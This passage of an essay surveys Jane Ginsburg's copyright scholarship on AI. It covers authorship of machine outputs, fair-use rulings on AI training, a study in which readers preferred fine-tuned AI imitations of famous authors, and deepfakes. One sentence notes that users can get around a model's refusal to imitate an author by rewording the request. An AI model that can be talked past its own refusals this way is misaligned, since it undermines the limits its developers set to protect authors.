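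The other reform is the British rule, which names as author whoever made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work. Ginsburg and Budiardjo object to treating the person who orders a work as its author. Somebody who asks a friend for a poem about the moon in iambic pentameter is not the poem's author, but under such a rule would become an author by giving the same order to a computer. Because Congress wrote the 1976 Act to apply the same principles to every technology, Ginsburg and Budiardjo fear that a looser definition would spread to ordinary cases and let people who contribute only ideas claim other people's work.

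They are more open to protection outside copyright, but they want evidence that anyone needs it. Nobody can claim a natural right as the creator of an authorless output, so the case for protecting it has to rest on incentives. Software copyright, patents, trade secrets and contracts already protect the companies that build the machines. None of these stops a stranger from copying an output. That may not matter for music that a computer composes to fit one film, but it could matter for computer-written news reports, which anyone can republish. In 2019 they thought it premature to design a new right.

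### "Humanist Copyright" and the courts

In *Humanist Copyright*, Ginsburg (2025) places this theory in a longer history, starting with the printing privileges that preceded copyright. She examines how far American law "does (and does not)" honour human authorship, then turns to AI. She argues that a system's output is a work of authorship only if human participation "determinatively caused" its creation. The phrase is broader than conception and execution, and on its own it doesn't settle how much a detailed prompt counts.

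By then the courts were deciding *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it made. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed the machine as its sole author and himself only as the copyright's owner. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal, partly because the copyright statute's provisions on an author's lifespan and heirs make little sense for a machine. Ginsburg had made the same kind of argument about the Berne Convention.

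Under her 2019 theory, Thaler might have done better to name himself as the author. If his machine needed no creative input from a user, he was in the same position as Cohen with AARON. He later argued that he was the author, but the D.C. Circuit held that he had raised the point too late.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the government had urged it to decline. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse it, and that the justices may still take up the question in another case.

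Thaler's application excluded any human author, so the case offers little guidance on people who direct an AI system closely. The Copyright Office addressed them in a January 2025 report. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the Office concluded that generative AI does not yet give users enough control over the results to own them, though courts must judge each work on its facts. The Office's reasoning is close to Ginsburg and Budiardjo's requirement of control over execution. People can still register their own contributions. In 2023, the Office accepted the text and arrangement of a comic book but not its individual AI-generated images.

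*Allen v. Perlmutter* will test that position. Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney and says he revised his prompts at least 624 times. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in August 2025 he asked a federal court in Colorado to rule for him without a trial. The latest step the Artificial Inventor Project lists in the case is his reply of 16 January 2026. Under the 2019 theory, the number of prompts wouldn't help him much unless the prompts gave him control over how Midjourney made the picture.

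### Objections to the human-author rule

In 1993 Arthur Miller of Harvard thought it far from clear that courts would require a human author, and wrote that the Constitution does not demand that authors be "flesh and blood". The D.C. Circuit has since held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It did not decide what the Constitution requires, so Miller could still be right that Congress has the power to change the rule.

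In 2016, Robert Denicola also doubted that the law had such a rule, but his main objection was practical. He wanted to treat whoever starts the computer as the author, because deciding when a computer stops being a tool is difficult and "ultimately pointless". The public gets the same benefit from a picture however someone made it. Cooper (2025) strengthens the practical point by describing an "infinite spectrum" of uses of generative AI, starting with those that barely affect the finished work.

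Ginsburg and Budiardjo reply that copyright has always depended on how a work was made as well as what it looks like. Two songwriters who independently write the same tune can each own a copyright in it, but someone who copies it cannot. Judges and juries can also decide hard factual questions about who contributed what. This doesn't solve the problem of proof, because a person who hides the use of AI may obtain a copyright that an honest applicant would not, and no definition of authorship can prevent that.

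Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, thinks that creativity will increasingly consist of asking the right questions. If he is right, copyright won't protect much of what people contribute, because it will count as ideas. Ginsburg and Budiardjo would accept this, since they would rather leave some valuable things without copyright than let people own ideas.

In *Posthuman Copyright*, Blaszczyk names Ginsburg among the scholars who speak of human creativity but defend a rule that requires little of it, and says that they sometimes fight "the strawman of the machine author". He argues that copyright has favoured powerful corporations over authors for more than a century. A company can be the legal author of its employees' work, and a modest human contribution to an AI-generated work may be enough for protection. The rule therefore lets institutions sound loyal to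 authors without protecting their income.

The Illusion of More's *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk* defends the human-author rule and argues that the dispute over AI has given a new opening to people who already doubted that copyright was about humans. That may explain the timing of Blaszczyk's attack, but it doesn't answer the point about corporations. Ginsburg has a better answer, because she has never claimed that American law serves authors well. She has criticised its treatment of film directors since the 1980s, and "Humanist Copyright" covers the law's failures as well as its successes. Blaszczyk is probably right that the human-author rule won't do much for a writer's income. But he wants copyright to serve authors better, and extending it to outputs without a human author would not obviously do that.

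### If computers can plan

In 2019 Ginsburg and Budiardjo wrote that computers "today, and for proximate tomorrows" could not form creative plans. As of late 2026, this is no longer true in any ordinary sense of "plan". An AI agent asked in one sentence for a picture book about a lost sheep can outline the story, decide how the characters look, write the text, make the pictures and redo those that don't match.

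Ginsburg had rejected intent as a requirement for human authors, so she couldn't consistently rule out the agent for lacking it. The aviator also drew on command, so it doesn't help her case that the agent starts work only when somebody asks. She and Budiardjo could still trace everything an agent does to code and training that people supplied. That explains where the agent's abilities came from, but it doesn't show that any person planned this particular book.

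The legal argument about the humans involved holds even without the factual premise. The user who typed one sentence has supplied only an idea, as the prince did, and the developer could not have anticipated the request, so neither is the author. The more of the planning an agent does, the weaker the user's claim becomes.

But Ginsburg and Budiardjo also wrote that a human-author rule was "irrelevant" to authorless outputs, because no one had both conceived and executed them. An agent that plans the book and makes it does both, so only the human-author rule keeps it from being an author, as with the macaque who took his own picture. Motoarcă accepts this implication in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, arguing that if anyone is entitled to the copyright in AI-generated art under existing authorship law, it is the AI itself, though he would leave such art in the public domain for now.

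Ginsburg's conclusion therefore depends much more on the human-author rule than it did in 2019. She has defended that rule separately in "People Not Machines" and "Humanist Copyright", and a federal appeals court agreed with her in *Thaler*. The rule is also safer to rely on than a prediction about computers, because no improvement in AI can refute it.

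## What has she said about training AI on copyrighted works?

Developers train AI models on copies of books, articles and pictures, often without asking anyone. Those works' authors may have a claim over the copying even if nobody owns what a model produces. In the United States, the claim usually depends on whether the copying is fair use, a defence that Ginsburg thought courts had interpreted too broadly well before they had to apply it to AI.

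### The four factors

The Copyright Act directs judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work (a novel gets more protection than a factual report)
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel in a review is safe, because the review has a different purpose and nobody will read it instead of the novel. A harsh review may hurt sales, but courts count only the sales an author loses to a substitute.

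In 1990 the federal judge Pierre Leval proposed asking whether a use was "transformative", meaning roughly that it adds something new and serves a different purpose. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". Courts later extended it to copying that produced no new work of art. Google scanned millions of library books so that people could search them and see short snippets, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that this was fair use.

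Jing argues in the online publication ProMarket that the test worked because transformative uses rarely competed with the originals. AI training breaks that pattern because it may be both very transformative and very good at displacing the works it copies.

### "Permitted but Paid" and the Warhol case

In "Fair Use: For Free or 'Permitted but Paid'?" (2014), Ginsburg objected that fair use allows only two outcomes, in which either the author can forbid the use or the user can proceed without paying. She thought people who build on an earlier work to create a new one should often be free to do so without payment. But courts had also begun to excuse businesses and institutions that distributed whole works in useful new ways, and for some of these uses she preferred to allow the use but require payment. Many European countries treat home copying this way, with a levy on blank media and devices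 that goes to authors and performers.

Her 2020 article "Fair Use in the United States: Transformed, Deformed, Reformed?" criticised the transformative test more directly. She argued that the test had taken over the whole fair use analysis, and that once a judge called a use transformative, discussion of the market factor tended merely to repeat that finding. She also saw signs that courts were correcting this, and the Supreme Court soon took a case that let it do the same.

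Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the photograph once as a reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture in the series to Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

Ginsburg, Peter Menell and Shyamkrishna Balganesh filed a brief supporting Goldsmith in 2022. They argued from the text of the Copyright Act, which gives authors control over derivative works, defined to include any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". A film transforms the novel it is based on, but the producer still needs a licence. If new meaning or a new message were enough for fair use, the right over derivative works would protect very little.

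In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith. It considered only the purpose factor, and only the foundation's licence to the magazine. The photograph and Warhol's portrait both served to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and the licence was commercial, so the foundation needed a further justification for the copying, and it had none. The majority shared the professors' worry about derivative works, which Goldsmith's lawyers had also raised. In *Fair Use in the US Redux*, Ginsburg (2024) compared the decision with *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Court had excused the copying of functional computer code. She asked whether the two decisions together had expanded fair use for code while narrowing it for some kinds of art, and what this meant for machine learning.

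### Inputs, outputs and licences

AI developers usually defend training by arguing that the copying had a new purpose because the model produces new text. Ginsburg (2024), in *AI Input Data and Fair Use*, suggested considering the copying separately from the output. The first copies to consider are those a developer makes to assemble its training data, and a court can ask whether they are fair even if no output ever infringes.

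The answer may then depend on whether anyone sells works for training. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to one AI company and a second company copies the same archive without paying. The second company uses the archive for a different purpose than a subscriber who reads the news, but for the same purpose as the first company. Ginsburg argued that, after the Warhol decision, commercial copying of this kind might fail the purpose factor unless the developer had a "compelling justification". She noted that markets for training licenses existed or were emerging, notably in news and scholarly publishing.

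A licensing market therefore helps authors twice, because a lost licence fee is also a market harm. Critics find this circular, because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. In Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law should not recognise lost revenue from licences for fair uses as a harm, and that recognising it would give large media companies more power.

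Courts can partly avoid this circularity. Since a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, many have counted only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. News archives arguably meet that standard because publishers sell them to AI companies, but an individual novelist in 2023 had almost no one to sell training rights to. Some of the existing deals may also be attempts to avoid a lawsuit, which would make them weak evidence of what the law requires. Ginsburg's argument is better suited to the *New York Times* than to most of the book authors who have sued.

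The US Copyright Office released its own report on AI training in May 2025. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Office's view that training a general model on a large, varied dataset "will often be transformative". But the Office listed lost sales, lost licences and market dilution as possible harms. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the Office's conclusion that the public benefits of AI do not excuse unlicensed copying where licences are available or likely to be feasible. This conclusion is close to Ginsburg's position. She wrote an editorial on the report for a British journal in August 2025. The report doesn't bind courts, and it was still a pre-publication version in July 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright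 Office's AI Training Report* (2026).

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two federal judges in California ruled on book authors' claims within days of each other in June 2025, and both rejected the argument about lost training licences.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training of Claude "exceedingly transformative" and held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He dismissed the worry about competing books by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection. The company settled for $1.5 billion, covering about 500,000 titles. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, dates the court's final approval to July 2026. The settlement was for the pirated copies and did not change the ruling on training.

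The developer also won in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the market dilution theory, which holds that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a sentence. The thirteen authors lost because they had produced hardly any evidence of market dilution. In *Training on Trial*, Bruni (2026) writes that the two judges diverged on market harm and pirated copies.

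According to the Mass Law Blog, dilution has no counterpart in the statute or earlier cases, because courts had always tied lost sales to copying and similarity. The statute's wording supports Ginsburg more than that suggests, because it directs courts to consider the effect of "the use", which here is the copying of millions of books. An older software case, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), is harder for her to answer. Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, and a federal appeals court found this to be fair use although the games competed with Sega's own. She could respond that Accolade copied to reach functional details that copyright doesn't protect, whereas a language model learns from the expression itself.

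### Would readers prefer the machine?

Chhabria had in effect told authors what evidence to bring, and Ginsburg supplied some of it through an experiment she ran with two computer and information scientists. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether AI could imitate well-known authors better than trained human writers could. They revised the paper in November 2025 and again a year later.

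Ginsburg and her co-authors recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. The writers imitated 50 award-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

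For the second part, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, which means they gave the existing model further training on that author's writing. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the human writers' assignments were based on.

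The judges saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. They were the 28 writers, who judged only each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 means the judges preferred the AI passage, a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human one, and 1 means no preference.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
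| Prompted AI: closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted AI: quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned AI: closeness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned AI: quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference, while general readers had already preferred the quality of the prompted text. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, apparently because fine-tuning removed clichés and other signs of AI writing. The researchers found no passages that the fine-tuned models had copied word for word from the books.

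The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author. At the study's rates, a human writer would earn $25,000 for a 100,000-word novel, while the raw AI text would cost between $25 and $276. The AI figure excludes the considerable work of turning the text into a coherent book.

### From preferences to market harm

Courts want to know whether copying reduces authors' sales. Chhabria asked whether a model can generate competing books, whether these compete in the plaintiffs' own markets, how many sales they take, and how much worse off the authors are than if developers could not copy their books. Chakrabarty and his co-authors think their findings are relevant to all four questions.

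The results help most with the first question and with Chhabria's guess that famous authors with a distinctive voice had less to fear than beginners. If readers prefer an $81 imitation of that voice to one by a skilled human, fame may protect them less than he thought.

But the readers compared the AI's passages with graduate students' imitations, not with the real author's writing. Someone who prefers the AI's imitation of Rushdie to a student's may still buy Rushdie's own books. The passages were also far shorter than a novel, and the readers didn't have to pay for them. Nor did the readers know that AI had written half of what they saw. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that telling them might change the results, though they suspect a low price could attract buyers anyway.

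The study is weakest on Chhabria's last question, about a world without the copying. To answer it, the researchers would have needed a comparison model fine-tuned on different literary prose, such as licensed novels or books out of copyright. Such a model might also have avoided clichés and pleased readers with its quality, even if it imitated the author's voice less well. The size of an author's collected works made no difference to the gains, which is consistent with that possibility. The models the researchers prompted date from 2024, so newer ones may benefit less from fine-tuning.

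In the paper, Ginsburg and her co-authors think that fine-tuning a model on one author's books should not be fair use if people use it to imitate that author. They think the case for fair use is stronger for a general model, because it has many uses that don't threaten any particular writer. They suggest letting developers train general models on copyrighted books if the models refuse to imitate individual authors, except in parody, or perhaps if AI text is clearly labeled. They admit that users can get around refusals by rewording a request.

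This largely answers a question that Ginsburg raised in 2024, in her article on AI inputs and in a chapter called "AI Outputs 'in the style of . . .'". Copyright doesn't protect style, so a human writer may freely imitate Ernest Hemingway. She replies that a person learns a style by reading, whereas an AI developer has to make copies. That copying can be unlawful even if the output is lawful.

### The government and the first appeal

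The Justice Department took the opposite view on 1 September 2026, in a statement of interest supporting OpenAI against the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs. According to Shimel, a publisher who objects strongly to the filing, the department considers training highly transformative and copying whole works compatible with fair use. The department also wanted courts to disregard market dilution unless plaintiffs could link their losses to outputs that resemble their works or directly replace them. It argued that restricting training could let China overtake the United States in AI.

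A court doesn't have to follow the statement. If it did, the reader study would lose much of its legal force, because the winning passages didn't copy the authors' words. As Shimel points out, the argument about China is outside the four factors, although judges can consider the public benefits of a use.

Four weeks later, the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), which Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a legal search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used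 the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Ross's search engine showed customers only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy, and never the headnotes. The Third Circuit still found that copying the headnotes was not fair use, so the case supports Ginsburg's view that an input can infringe even when the outputs don't. It supports her less on generative AI, because the court noted that Ross's system created no new expression. Ross also copied the headnotes to build a replacement for one particular product, and few novelists face a rival who has done that with their books.

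Both sides of the wider dispute reacted quickly to the ruling. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, treated it as a warning to AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the ruling on fair use and merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

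### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

European law handles training differently. An EU exception allows text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them by computer, but owners can opt out of commercial mining. In November 2025 a Munich court had to decide how far the exception extends. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts.

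The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made to prepare training data. But it held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text inside a model is a copy. It held that the exception does not cover such a copy, because storing a song goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model that did not store the pictures it learned from was not an infringing copy.

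Ginsburg wrote a commentary on the Munich decision with Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi, which a German law journal published in March 2026. It examines the case through German doctrine, comparative law and international copyright. International copyright matters because the Berne Convention gives authors control over copying "in any manner or form". If a model contains copies, a developer that trains it in a permissive country could still infringe by distributing it in a stricter one. The same month, Ginsburg and three co-authors released a paper on language models reproducing copyrighted books.

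### Deepfakes

Ginsburg and Graeme Austin also wrote a 2025 study of American and international law on deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of a person's face or voice. Copyright gives the person imitated little help. Nobody is the author of their own face, and the rights in a photograph normally belong first to the photographer. A recording company may own a singer's recordings, but American copyright law lets others imitate how they sound. A singer whose voice is cloned therefore has to rely on other laws, such as the right of publicity, which varies from state to state.
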